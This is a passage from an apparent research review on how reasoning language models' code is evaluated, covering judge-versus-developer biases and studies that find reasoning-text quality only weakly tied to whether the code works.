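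Someone who asks for a whole program, such as a game or a photo gallery, will probably welcome sensible error messages and a feature they forgot to mention. When a model only has to fill in a few lines of an existing file, the same thoroughness can lead it to write a helper function that the file already contains. If thinking leads a model to consider more cases and write more code, it should help more with the whole programs in *BigCodeArena* than with completions in an editor.

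This could explain why reasoning models do so well in votes on whole programs and so unevenly in DevBench, but no one has tested it directly. One test would be to have the same models write whole programs and fill gaps in similar ones, and have the same people vote on both. The explanation also fits developers better than it fits DevBench's judge, which tended to reward unnecessary helper functions.

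LLM judges may also differ from developers in what they value, and the difference may depend on the task. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges gave more weight than developers to whether a code completion was functional, and too little weight to clarity when code was being edited. Developers seemed to treat an edit as a chance to improve the code, while the judges mostly checked whether it made the requested change. A judge that matches developers on one kind of task may therefore need to be checked again on another.

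### Good reasoning text is not the same as good code

Some studies of reasoning models that write code rate the text the models produce while thinking, rather than the code itself. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked 21 people to assess six models' reasoning on 100 BigCodeBench tasks. The most common problem was incomplete reasoning, especially a failure to consider edge cases. Yet completeness was only weakly related to whether the code worked. Its rank correlation with failure was −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the rest.

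*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that faulty reasoning can also lead to correct code. In one of its datasets, experts judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correct on only 70 of 230 coding tasks. The finished program may not contain the mistake made in the reasoning, so a low rating for the reasoning is weak evidence of how useful a developer would find the program.

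The reasoning text can still show which aspects of coding a model addresses. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted what they found in 1,150 reasoning texts into 15 kinds of action. One was checking style, which appeared mainly on more complex tasks, so the reasoning sometimes covers more than correctness. But the study related these actions only to Pass@1. Someone would have to rate the code itself to find out whether the style checks made it more readable.
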